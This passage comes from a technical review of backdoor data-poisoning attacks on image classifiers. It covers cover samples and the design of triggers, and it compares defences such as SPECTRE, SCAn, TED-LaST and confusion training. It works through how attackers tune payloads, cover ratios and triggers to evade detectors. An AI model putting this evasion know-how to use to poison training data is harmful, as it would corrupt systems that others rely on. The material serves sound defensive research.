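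Whether the cover samples are worth their cost depends on how likely the victim is to use SPECTRE. Without any, the attack succeeds 89.0% of the time if the victim doesn't clean the data and 9.1% of the time if they do. With 200, the figures are 74.1% and 78.2%. If $q$ is the probability that the victim uses SPECTRE, the two options are equally good when

$$89.0-79.9\,q=74.1+4.1\,q$$

which gives a $q$ of about 18%. An attacker who thinks SPECTRE is more likely than that should add the cover samples.

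This calculation applies to only one small network. On the larger ResNet-18, SPECTRE removed 90.2% of Adap-Blend's payload, so 200 cover samples aren't always enough to hide 150 payload samples.

### More payload at the same cover ratio

The result depends on the payload as well as the cover ratio. Qi and colleagues also varied the payload while keeping the ratio at 1 for Adap-Blend and 2 for Adap-Patch. The table compares the success rates with those of plain Blend, which has no cover samples.

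| Payload samples | Blend | Adap-Blend | Difference in points | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.7% | 18.1% | 51.6 | 75.1% |
| 100 | 81.4% | 58.2% | 23.2 | 83.0% |
| 150 | 89.0% | 76.5% | 12.5 | 97.5% |

Cover samples reduce attack success much more when the payload is small. With 50 payload samples, Adap-Blend's success rate is about a quarter of plain Blend's, although both attacks use the same number of mislabelled pictures. The two attacks also use different training triggers, but at 150 payload samples that difference alone did not change the success rate. With only 50 payload samples, the network may not learn the faint trigger well enough for the stronger test-time version to offset the effect of the cover samples.

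The attacker has a reason to add payload samples, but too many make the attack easier to detect. With up to 200 payload samples, SPECTRE removed less than 30% of Adap-Blend's payload. When the attack used no cover samples, SPECTRE removed more than 65% once there were at least 150 payload samples. By about 1,000 payload samples, both Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch were much easier to detect, even though Qi and colleagues had increased the number of cover samples in proportion.

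They explain that the trigger becomes statistically more significant as more pictures carry it, so the network learns a strong signal for it despite the cover samples. Another possible reason is that a larger group is easier to find even if it is no further from the clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 payload samples are about 17% of the pictures with the target label, compared with about 3% for 150. By Tran and colleagues' formula, this increase lowers the distance that guarantees detection from about $14\sigma$ to about $6\sigma$. Measuring the silhouette score at each payload size would help to separate the two explanations.

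A larger payload doesn't always make the trigger more reliable, either, as Tajalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests at a 5% poisoning rate showed.

### CASSOCK and the design of the trigger

Wang and colleagues tried to improve source-specific attacks by changing the triggers instead of the number of cover samples. Their baseline puts the same small square on payload and cover samples. Their attack, CASSOCK, has three versions.

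The transparency version is the revised attack described earlier, which uses a nearly transparent square on the payload samples and an opaque one on the cover samples and at test time.

The content version builds the trigger from features of the target class. If the target class is "horse", the attacker takes ten horse pictures that a trained network classifies with high confidence and looks for the small regions that produce this answer. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker chooses a mask $w$ that minimises

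$$\sum_i L\big(F(w\cdot x_i+(1-w)\cdot\text{noise}),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is a horse picture, $F$ is the network, $t$ is the target class and $L$ is the classification loss. The first term keeps the regions that the network needs to recognise a horse when noise replaces everything else. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, shrinks the mask to remove regions that aren't needed. The attacker then pastes the resulting pieces into a corner of both payload and cover samples. (For handwritten digits, half of the picture comes from the trigger.)

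This makes the training task harder. A dog picture with pieces of a horse keeps the label "dog", while a plane picture with the same pieces gets the label "horse". Wang and colleagues found that the class boundaries became unclear, so they added a term to the training loss that they describe as pulling samples with the same label together and pushing other samples apart. Without this term, the content version did worse on clean accuracy, attack success and false triggers.

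The combined version uses the target-class trigger, makes it transparent on payload samples and opaque on cover samples, and keeps the extra loss term. The table shows the success and false-trigger rates, averaged over six runs, and the share of 100 poisoned datasets that SCAn flagged.

| Dataset | Version | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate | Datasets flagged by SCAn | Changes the training loss |
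|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 92.8% | 13.7% | 64% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Transparency | 95.3% | 1.5% | 35% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Content | 93.5% | 2.7% | 3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Combined | 96.3% | 1.7% | 0% | Yes |
| GTSRB | Baseline | 93.4% | 15.1% | 61% | No |
| GTSRB | Transparency | 95.9% | 2.3% | 31% | No |
| GTSRB | Content | 94.6% | 3.5% | 0% | Yes |
| GTSRB | Combined | 96.2% | 1.9% | 0% | Yes |

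The transparency version gives a poison-only attacker most of the benefit. It raises the success rate and cuts the false-trigger rate by more than 80%, so an attacker doesn't always have to trade one for the other. The success rate rose most in face recognition, from 48.7% to 86.1%, with no false triggers in either case.

The method also worked with less conspicuous triggers on CIFAR-10. With a simulated reflection, the success rate was 92.5% and the false-trigger rate was 5.6%. The rates were 90.8% and 4.4% with a clean-label attack that hides the trigger in the payload samples, and 94.7% and 2.9% with a slight warp of the picture.

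The near-perfect evasion of SCAn is less relevant to data poisoning. Wang and colleagues consider two kinds of victim. One outsources training and inspects the finished network. The other collects data from the public, trains the network and uses SCAn to clean the data. The second victim's attacker can only poison the data and can't interfere with training. The content and combined versions need a modified training loss, so this attacker can't use them as described. Of the new SCAn results, only the transparency version's 35% and 31% clearly apply to this attacker.

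The difference may be smaller than it looks. As written, the formula for the extra term only adds the ordinary classification loss again for a few pictures from the source class, the target class and the payload. An attacker might get a similar effect by submitting duplicates of those pictures, which Wang and colleagues didn't test, though a victim could easily remove exact copies.

It is also hard to say how much the cover samples affect the SCAn rates. Payload samples in the content version contain real features of the target class, so they should look more like that class inside the network regardless of the cover samples. The baseline rate of 64% is surprisingly low too, since SCAn caught nearly all contaminated classes with very few false alarms in Tang and colleagues' own tests. The payload was smaller here, with 250 samples on CIFAR-10 instead of 1,000, which makes detection with SCAn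 harder.

The results for two defences that inspect or repair a trained network followed the same order. An extended Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger between every pair of classes, detected 41% of the baseline networks on CIFAR-10, 22% of the transparency networks and none of the others. Februus cuts out the region that most influences a prediction and fills the hole with generated pixels. It repaired 60.8% of triggered pictures for the baseline, 27.1% for the transparency version, 11.3% for the content version and 5.7% for the combined version.

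On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues kept the payload at 10% of the source class and raised the cover samples from 10% to 60% of the cover classes. The false-trigger rate and the success rate fell in all four attacks. They attribute both drops to cover samples weakening the trigger's effect on the source class as well as on the others. Clean accuracy rose slightly, perhaps because pictures with a square and a correct label add variety to the training data. When they instead kept the cover samples at 10% and raised the payload from 10% to 60%, the success rate and the false-trigger rate both rose.

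Tang and colleagues found no loss of success as they added cover samples, which seems to contradict this result, but their highest cover ratio was 0.5. If Wang and colleagues' percentages refer to all eight cover classes, their ratios ran from 8 to 48, and their largest experiment had 24,000 cover samples, almost half of CIFAR-10. A poison-only attacker is very unlikely to control that much of a dataset. Cover samples from other classes could well be harmless to the attack at a ratio of 0.5 and harmful at 48.

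Planting several source-specific backdoors in the same network lowered the success of all the attacks and caused more false triggers. Further training on clean data also weakened the attacks. After 100 passes through a small clean set, the baseline's success rate fell to 61%, while the CASSOCK versions kept higher rates.

### Cover samples combined with partial triggers

In a paper mainly about a detector, Mo and colleagues trained networks with and without cover samples in twelve attack designs. They used equal numbers of cover and payload samples, and took the cover samples from classes that were not under attack. Half of the designs put only part of the trigger on each training picture and used the whole trigger at test time. Some designs had a single target class, while in others the target depended on the source class, or on both the source class and the strength of the trigger.

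| Target class depends on | Trigger in training | CIFAR-10, no cover samples | CIFAR-10, cover samples | ImageNet100, no cover samples | ImageNet100, cover samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one target) | Whole | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing (one target) | Partial | 100% | 69.7% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Source class | Whole | 97.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Source class | Partial | 76.9% | 79.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
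| Source class and trigger strength | Whole | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Source class and trigger strength | Partial | 78.3% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 88.8% |

The figures are attack success rates. On GTSRB, every design reached 100%, so that dataset can't show any cost.

With one target class on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed at 100% with cover samples alone but was 69.7% with cover samples with partial triggers. The trigger also changed, from a 6-by-6-pixel square in the first test to a Hello Kitty image over the whole picture in the second, because the square was too small to divide. The drop in success therefore can't be attributed to partial triggers alone.

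Comparing the two results for the Hello Kitty image avoids this problem. Partial triggers without cover samples gave 100% attack success, and adding cover samples lowered it by 30 points. The ImageNet100 tests also avoid the problem, because Mo and colleagues used the Hello Kitty image in every design. Neither cover samples nor partial triggers reduced attack success on their own, but using both lowered it by 13 points, so the loss seems to come from the combination.

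That result is surprising given Qi and colleagues' component test, where weakening the training trigger recovered much of the attack success lost to cover samples. But cover samples had greatly reduced attack success with the ordinary trigger in that test, whereas they did not reduce it with the whole trigger in Mo and colleagues' tests, so there was no loss for partial triggers to reverse.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 77.9% to 86.4% across the twelve designs, and adding cover samples sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. If training varied that much, a difference of two or three percentage points in the attack success rate means little.

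### Why cover samples are cheap in some attacks and costly in others

Whether cover samples share classes with the payload should make a large difference. Take all the triggered training pictures with a certain set of features, such as a red octagon. Suppose these features appear in a fraction $s$ of the payload samples and a fraction $u$ of the cover samples, and let $r$ be the cover ratio. A network that uses only the trigger and these features minimises its training loss by giving the target class the probability

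$$p=\frac{s}{s+r\,u}$$

If payload and cover samples come from the same classes in the same proportions, $u$ equals $s$ and the probability is $1/(1+r)$, which falls from 1/2 at $r = 1$ to 1/6 at $r = 5$. If no cover sample has the features, $u$ is zero and the probability stays at 1, however many cover samples there are.

Real classes overlap, so most source-specific attacks lie in between. Suppose the features appear in 50% of payload samples and 5% of cover samples. The probability is then 95% at a ratio of 0.5, 56% at 8 and 17% at 48. This would explain why Tang and colleagues saw no drop in attack success at low ratios, while Wang and colleagues saw a drop at higher ratios.

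Attacks that deliberately suppress their own backdoor are a good test of the case with shared classes. Their cover samples keep the trigger from working while the owner checks the network. The attacker then asks the owner to delete the cover samples, for example under a privacy law, and the backdoor becomes active when the owner removes the samples' influence. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) drew cover samples at random, with no source class, added faint noise to them, and tested four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10. Success rates were 97.7% to 100% without cover samples, 51.8% to 63.4% at a ratio of 1, and 17.3% to 18.7% at a ratio of 5.

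These rates are close to the formula's 50% and 16.7%, although the formula gives a probability for each picture and the experiment counts how often the target class wins. The match may partly be luck, because on GTSRB the rates at a ratio of 5 were only 5% to 9%. Making the noise a hundred times fainter raised the patch trigger's success rate only from 17.7% to 20.6%, so the noise isn't what suppressed the backdoor. When Alam and colleagues removed the cover samples and retrained the affected parts of the system, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 returned to 99.3%, which shows that the cover samples had caused the drop.

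Their results also show that a higher cover ratio can defeat a detector by disabling the backdoor. They ran three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on the network with the patch trigger. All three detected the backdoor at a ratio of 1, but two missed it at a ratio of 3 and the third missed it at 4. Alam and colleagues attribute this to the trigger no longer working consistently. An attacker would gain little from this evasion unless they could have the cover samples deleted later. With Adap-Blend and 200 cover samples, by contrast, SPECTRE found none of the payload even though the trigger still worked 74.1% of the time.

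The number of samples these attacks use can also be a problem. One warping trigger needed a payload of 10% of the training set, so using five cover samples per payload sample means adding about 25,000 cover samples on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point in that case, and by less with the other triggers.

Two other deletion attacks show the same decline. In *BadFU* (2025), which targets federated learning, the success rate before deletion fell from about 40% to below 20% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the cover ratio rose from 0.5 to 2. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the rate fell from 35.1% to 12.7% on CIFAR-10 as the ratio rose from 0.5 to 3.

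In the attack by Zhao and colleagues, cover samples suppress the backdoor even though they share no classes with the payload. The payload is clean-label, so all of it comes from the target class, while the cover samples come from the other classes, where the attacker wants the trigger to work. This suggests a more exact explanation, that the loss in attack success depends on whether cover samples come from the classes the attacker wants misclassified. In most dirty-label attacks, those classes also supply the payload. The numbers aren't comparable with those for the other attacks, because Zhao and colleagues generate a different trigger for each picture and add a second learned pattern to the cover samples.

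Qi and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested Adap-Patch's triggers with source-specific labels. That attack and Adap-Patch used the same patches and cover ratio, but only Adap-Patch took cover samples from the classes it was meant to attack.

| Payload samples | Success rate, cover samples from other classes | Success rate, cover samples from every class |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.4% | 75.1% |
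| 100 | 100% | 83.0% |
| 150 | 100% | 97.5% |

The difference is in the expected direction and is largest when the payload is small. The cover samples may not explain all of it, since the source-specific attack also takes its whole payload from one class and only has to work on that class.

Mo and colleagues' results also support the explanation. Across the three datasets, they made twelve comparisons in which the target depended on the source class and the cover samples came from elsewhere. Adding cover samples lowered the success rate in only one comparison, by 6 points. It raised the rate in five and left it unchanged in six, including all four on GTSRB.

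Their 69.7% result is harder to explain. They say that the cover samples came from classes outside those under attack, but the attack used a single target for every class, so it isn't clear which classes those were. If the success rate included pictures from the classes that supplied cover samples, the explanation predicts a drop. The design also closely resembles Adap-Blend, which cuts the same image into the same 16 pieces and had a success rate of 76.5%.

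A strong trigger can keep attack success high even when cover and payload samples come from the same classes. Qi and colleagues' four-patch attack succeeded 98.8% of the time with two cover samples per payload sample. The formula predicts about 33%, but it assumes the same trigger in training and at test time, while this attack used a much stronger one at test time.

Separate classes don't guarantee a high success rate either. The baseline reached only 48.7% in face recognition. Besides the complexity of the task, the sunglasses may have lowered the rate by hiding part of each face, making the source person harder to tell apart from the people in the cover samples. In the formula, this would bring $u$ closer to $s$, so the cover samples would suppress the trigger on the source person almost as much as on everyone else.

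## Detection methods that do not rely on final-layer clusters

Cover samples can shrink the gap between payload and clean samples in a network's final representations, but an attack leaves other traces. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned training data, examines which properties of poisoned samples an attacker can't suppress without substantially weakening the attack. One candidate is how the network's representation of a triggered image changes from layer to layer. A stop sign with the yellow square starts out with the features of a stop sign, and at some layer the network has to start treating it as a speed limit sign. Another candidate is the link between the trigger and the target class, since the backdoor doesn't work without it. The trigger also has to be visible to the network, so a defender can look for it in the images.

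### The path through the layers

Mo and colleagues presented TED (topological evolution dynamics) in 2024. In 2025 they followed it with TED-LaST, a version meant for attacks that use cover samples and partial triggers. Both methods check the pictures that a network receives after deployment. The defender keeps clean reference pictures from every class and compares each new picture with them:

1. Classify the new picture, for example as "speed limit".
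2. At each layer, sort the reference pictures by how close that layer's output for them is to its output for the new picture.
3. Record the position of the closest reference picture from the predicted class.
4. Compare the resulting list of positions with the lists for clean pictures, and flag the new picture if its list is unusual.

For a network with $N$ layers, the list is

$$\text{TED}(x)=[K_1(x),K_2(x),\dots,K_N(x)]$$

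where $K_l(x)$ is the position recorded at layer $l$.

Suppose a network has five layers. A real speed-limit sign might have the list 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, because other speed-limit signs are among its closest neighbours from the start. A stop sign with the square might have 60, 45, 30, 4, 1. Both lists end in 1, so the last layer alone gives nothing away. To measure the difference, Mo and colleagues add up the changes from layer to layer:

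$$\text{CTD}(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N-1}\lvert K_{l+1}(x)-K_l(x)\rvert$$

In this invented example, the total is 4 for the real speed-limit sign and 59 for the stop sign. On CIFAR-10, triggered pictures generally had higher totals than clean pictures of the target class, even with the Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks. Cover samples probably hide this difference less well because they do little to make a stop sign resemble a speed-limit sign in the early layers.

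TED's weakness is that it uses a single outlier detector for all classes. If clean pictures of some hard class often start at position 60, the triggered stop sign's list no longer looks unusual. TED-LaST uses a separate detector for each predicted class and sets the threshold so that about 5% of that class's clean pictures exceed it. When Mo and colleagues added clean pictures from unrelated classes to a detector's training data, its performance fell, and the first extra class caused the largest drop.

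TED-LaST also gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well. At each layer, it links every reference picture to its nearest neighbours, about 45 for a set of 2,000. It then splits the pictures into the predicted class and all others, and calculates the modularity, which is high if many more links stay within the two groups than chance would produce. It rescales these values linearly to get the layer weights for that class, from 0 for the layer with the poorest separation to 1 for the layer with the clearest. The method multiplies each position in the list by its layer's weight before looking for outliers. The weighting helped most with triggered pictures whose positions changed little from layer to layer.

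Mo and colleagues tested each detector on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean pictures. They report precision, the share of flagged pictures that carry the trigger, and the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of triggered pictures caught. TED-LaST had a precision of at least 94.0% and an F1 score of at least 92.9% against Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

The two measures together determine the share of triggered pictures caught, which is easier to interpret. The table gives approximate values for methods including STRIP, which overlays other images on a picture and flags it if the predictions stay unusually consistent, and TeCo, which checks how predictions change as a picture becomes more corrupted.

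| Dataset | Attack | STRIP | TeCo | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 4% | 50% | 57% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 1% | 1% | 70% | 91% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Blend | 7% | 1% | 96% | 97% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Patch | 4% | 5% | 45% | 100% |

To see how much cover samples themselves matter, one can compare the detectors' F1 scores on the attack designs that Mo and colleagues trained both with and without them. The cover ratio was 1. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

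| Target class depends on | Trigger in training | TED, no cover samples | TED, cover samples | TED-LaST, no cover samples | TED-LaST, cover samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one target) | Whole | 93.1% | 88.2% | 98.0% | 90.3% |
| Nothing (one target) | Partial | 97.4% | 92.2% | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Source class | Whole | 93.9% | 83.3% | 95.5% | 94.6% |
| Source class | Partial | 75.3% | 67.1% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
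| Source class and trigger strength | Whole | 90.7% | 86.5% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Source class and trigger strength | Partial | 58.7% | 76.4% | 85.6% | 87.9% |

Cover samples lowered TED's score in five of the six designs, by 4 to 11 points. They lowered TED-LaST's score in four, by no more than 8 points. The two source-specific designs in the middle rows barely changed TED-LaST's score. On GTSRB, TED-LaST scored between 97.2% and 97.9% on every design with cover samples. Its lowest score on ImageNet100, which has larger images and 100 classes, was 87.1%.

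These tests probably count only the triggered pictures on which the attack succeeded. In the single-target design with cover samples and partial triggers, the attack worked 69.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, yet judging by its scores, TED-LaST caught over 99% of triggered pictures. A triggered picture of a truck that the network still classifies as a truck shouldn't stand out from other trucks, so counting such failures should have lowered the detection rate. Leaving them out is reasonable because they do no harm.

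The need for clean data is a bigger limitation. TED-LaST uses 200 correctly labelled clean images per class, or 2,000 for CIFAR-10. For GTSRB's 43 classes, that comes to 8,600 images, or 22% of the training set. The method also leaves the backdoor in the network, so the defender has to run it on every incoming image.

### What the network still knows after confusion training

A defender who has the training data can look for the link between the trigger and the target class. Qi and colleagues introduced one such method, confusion training, in the paper that retested the four cluster defences. Confusion training damages the network's ability to recognise ordinary pictures, then checks which training labels the network can still reproduce.

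The defender trains a network on the suspect dataset as usual, then continues training on two kinds of batches, one from the suspect dataset and one of clean pictures with random wrong labels. The wrongly labelled pictures get 19 times as much weight, and their labels change at every step so the network can't memorise them. The network gradually stops associating a red octagon with "stop". But no clean picture has a yellow square, so nothing in the wrongly labelled batches contradicts the link between the square and "speed limit". The defender flags training pictures whose labels the damaged network still predicts, but only in classes that a statistical test marks as suspicious.

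Qi and colleagues repeat this process six times. After each of the first five rounds, they keep only the pictures the network fits best, which amount to half of the training set after the first round and a hundredth after the fifth. On CIFAR-10, the last round therefore trains on 500 pictures. If all 150 payload samples are among them, their share of the training data rises from 0.3% to 30%.

Cover samples seem to offer little protection here. Suppose an attack on CIFAR-10 has one cover sample per payload sample, with the cover samples spread evenly over the nine other classes. Half of the triggered pictures then have the target label, and each other class has only about 5.6% of them. A network that can no longer use a picture's ordinary features does best by predicting the target class whenever it detects the trigger, unless there are more than nine cover samples per payload sample. This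 prediction doesn't match the cover samples' labels, so many cover samples should drop out in the early rounds, making the link between trigger and target stronger in the next round.

The results fit this explanation. In the table, clean pictures include cover samples, and the last column gives the success rate of a new network trained on the remaining data.

| Dataset | Attack | Payload removed | Clean pictures removed | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
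|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 100% | 1.5% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 96.0% | 2.8% | 100% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 96.2% | 3.5% | 84.8% | 2.2% |
| GTSRB | TaCT | 98.5% | 2.4% | 99.8% | 1.9% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Patch | 94.2% | 2.6% | 53.4% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Blend | 98.3% | 1.6% | 93.9% | 0.3% |

The cover ratio was 1 for TaCT. The paper lists ratios of 1 for Adap-Patch and 2 for Adap-Blend, the reverse of the original attacks, but these two entries look swapped. It also lists a larger payload for Adap-Blend on GTSRB, yet Spectral Signature, which deletes more when the payload is larger, deleted 25.4% of the clean pictures for Adap-Patch and only 17.9% for Adap-Blend. Either way, the tests stop at a ratio of 2, so they don't cover the much higher ratios at which the count predicts trouble.

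Confusion training also needs clean pictures, but the defender doesn't have to label them because the network trained on the suspect data can label them accurately enough. Qi and colleagues used 2,000 by default. With only 250 on CIFAR-10, confusion training still removed 100% of TaCT's payload, 92.7% of Adap-Blend's and 84.3% of Adap-Patch's, but it also deleted 17% to 21% of the clean pictures. Retrained networks still had about 92% clean accuracy and attack success rates of at most 2.1%.

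Detection was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, but its results varied widely and it often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. Qi and colleagues attribute this to those two networks being harder to train. Very small payloads lowered the detection rate somewhat for both adaptive attacks, and large payloads did the same for Adap-Patch. The procedure took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 77 for Spectral Signature.

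An attacker might try to make the backdoor depend on the ordinary features that confusion training destroys. TaCT already does this to some extent, because its trigger is meant to work only on the source class. Qi and colleagues also tried an attack in which the trigger shifts an image's predicted class to the next one. Confusion training removed 86.6% of the payload samples, and the attack's success rate after retraining was 5.7%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the network can still fit payload samples because triggered images remain unlike clean ones, but they stress that the defence has no formal guarantee.

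### Training the features without labels

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), another training-time defence, relies on the assumption that networks fit payload samples faster than clean ones. Early in training, it sets aside samples with unusually low loss, which it later uses to unlearn the backdoor. Cover samples undermine this assumption because their labels contradict those of the payload samples, making the payload samples harder to fit. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that the attack success rate after ABL was still 99.0% for TaCT, 99.9% for Adap-Patch and 95.1% for Adap-Blend.

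A defence called DBD worked much better on these three attacks, reducing the success rate to 2.0% for TaCT, 2.6% for Adap-Patch and 2.4% for Adap-Blend, with clean accuracy between 91.8% and 92.7%. DBD first trains the feature extractor without labels for 1,000 passes through the data, then trains the complete network for another 200 passes with only some of the labels.

This makes sense because a cover sample differs from a payload sample mainly in its label. If the network learns its features without labels, cover samples can't influence how those features represent the trigger, and false labels can't make the network treat the trigger as a feature of the target class. But DBD doesn't stop every attack. After DBD, a clean-label attack still succeeded 89.8% of the time, and an attack with a different trigger for each image succeeded 89.3% of the time.

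### Looking for the trigger in the pictures

Some methods examine the training images without using the poisoned network, so cover samples can't affect them through training. In Qi and colleagues' tests, one such method used a ready-made classifier to look for the unusual frequency patterns that triggers often leave in an image. On CIFAR-10, it removed 100% of TaCT's payload, 78.0% of Adap-Blend's and 65.3% of Adap-Patch's.

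The classifier seems to flag cover samples as well. It deleted 0.8% of the clean images when there was no attack and 1.1% with TaCT, where cover samples are counted as clean. The difference of 0.3 percentage points equals the cover samples' share of the TaCT training set. Deleting cover samples does no harm if the payload samples are deleted too. With Adap-Patch, however, roughly 52 payload samples remained, which was enough for the attack to reach a 98.5% success rate after retraining.

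On GTSRB, the same classifier deleted over 34% of the images even when the dataset was clean. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch also use fainter triggers in training than at test time, which makes the attacks harder to detect with or without cover samples. The lower detection rates for these two attacks are therefore weak evidence about the effect of cover samples.

SentiNet looks for a small region of a picture that dominates the network's prediction. It caught 94.4% of Adap-Patch's payload on CIFAR-10 and all of it on GTSRB, but less than 2% of Adap-Blend's, whose trigger covers the whole picture. For patch triggers, Qi and colleagues gave SentiNet the patches' locations, which a real defender wouldn't know, so the Adap-Patch results show only how well the method could work if it located the patches perfectly.

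### Steady predictions

STRIP relies on the trigger overpowering the rest of the picture. If a network labels any sign that has a yellow square on it "speed limit", mixing a triggered sign with pictures of other signs won't change the prediction much. Predictions for a clean sign should vary more.

Qi and colleagues used STRIP to filter training data, with a threshold that deletes about 10% of clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, it caught 50.7% of TaCT's payload but only 0.9% of Adap-Blend's and 0.5% of Adap-Patch's. Deleting 10% of the pictures at random would have caught more of both adaptive attacks' payloads, so STRIP rated these payloads as less suspicious than clean pictures.

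Cover samples could plausibly explain these results. When they come from every class, they should make the network's predictions for payload samples unusually uncertain, and STRIP flags only unusually certain predictions. TaCT's cover samples don't create this uncertainty for the source class, which may be why STRIP caught about half of its payload. A defender could also flag pictures with unusually uncertain predictions, but many ordinary, difficult pictures would probably be flagged too.

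STRIP's results on source-specific attacks are inconsistent, though. In Mo and colleagues' tests with a whole trigger in training, its F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 8.7% without cover samples and 94.6% with them. On GTSRB, it was 11.2% without them and 1.9% with them. Cover samples alone can't explain why the score rose on one dataset and fell on the other.

### Repairing the network

A defender can also try to remove the backdoor without finding the payload. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the network to ignore it. Neural attention distillation (NAD) instead makes a "teacher" by training the suspect network further, then trains a "student" to imitate the teacher's internal responses. Qi and colleagues gave both methods a small clean dataset and measured these attack success rates:

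| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Neural Cleanse | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 99.6% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 100% | 33.8% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 84.8% | 82.9% | 7.5% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Patch | 53.4% | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Blend | 93.9% | 42.7% | 26.1% |

NAD was more reliable than Neural Cleanse, whose 33.8% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 56.9 points. That spread fits one complete failure and two successes. Neural Cleanse did almost nothing against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, probably because it looks for small triggers.

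NAD lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7 to 9 points, but it also lowered it by nearly 7 points when there was no backdoor, so most of the loss comes from the method itself. On GTSRB, NAD hardly changed clean accuracy, but Adap-Blend still worked about a quarter of the time. Qi and colleagues suggest that NAD works less well there because the attack makes clean and poisoned images harder to distinguish in the representations that NAD distils.

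### How far the scores can be compared

TED-LaST's 93% and confusion training's 96.2% for Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 measure different things. TED-LaST detected images with the full-strength trigger at test time, while confusion training found training images with half of the trigger at lower opacity. Mo and colleagues also used a smaller network, ResNet-20, whose final representations separate Adap-Blend's payload less clearly than those of the ResNet-18 used by Qi and colleagues.

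Precision depends on how common triggered pictures are. Half of the test pictures in Mo and colleagues' experiments carried the trigger, which would be very unusual in practice. TED-LaST's scores for Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 imply that it flagged about 6% of clean pictures. If only 10 of every 1,000 incoming pictures had the trigger, TED-LaST would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 59 clean pictures, for a precision of roughly 14%.

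Papers don't always define attack success rate the same way. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding backdoors in trained networks, counts images that already belong to the target class, while Qi and colleagues exclude them. With those images included, a perfectly accurate CIFAR-10 network with no backdoor would score 10%, higher than the 7.5% that Adap-Blend achieved after NAD.

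An attack called "source-specific" may not use cover samples. Popovic and colleagues report detecting 74% to 100% of networks with source-specific backdoors, but their description of the attacks doesn't mention cover samples. Source-specific labels alone don't create the conflicting evidence that cover samples add, so these results don't show whether the detector would work against TaCT.

Popovic and colleagues note that papers use different scenarios, attacks, baselines and data, and that many don't publish or maintain their code. Abad and colleagues found that good results on easy datasets often didn't carry over to harder ones, which is a further reason for caution. Qi and colleagues tested confusion training on the full ImageNet dataset against three attacks. It removed at least 99.5% of the payload, but none of those attacks had cover samples.
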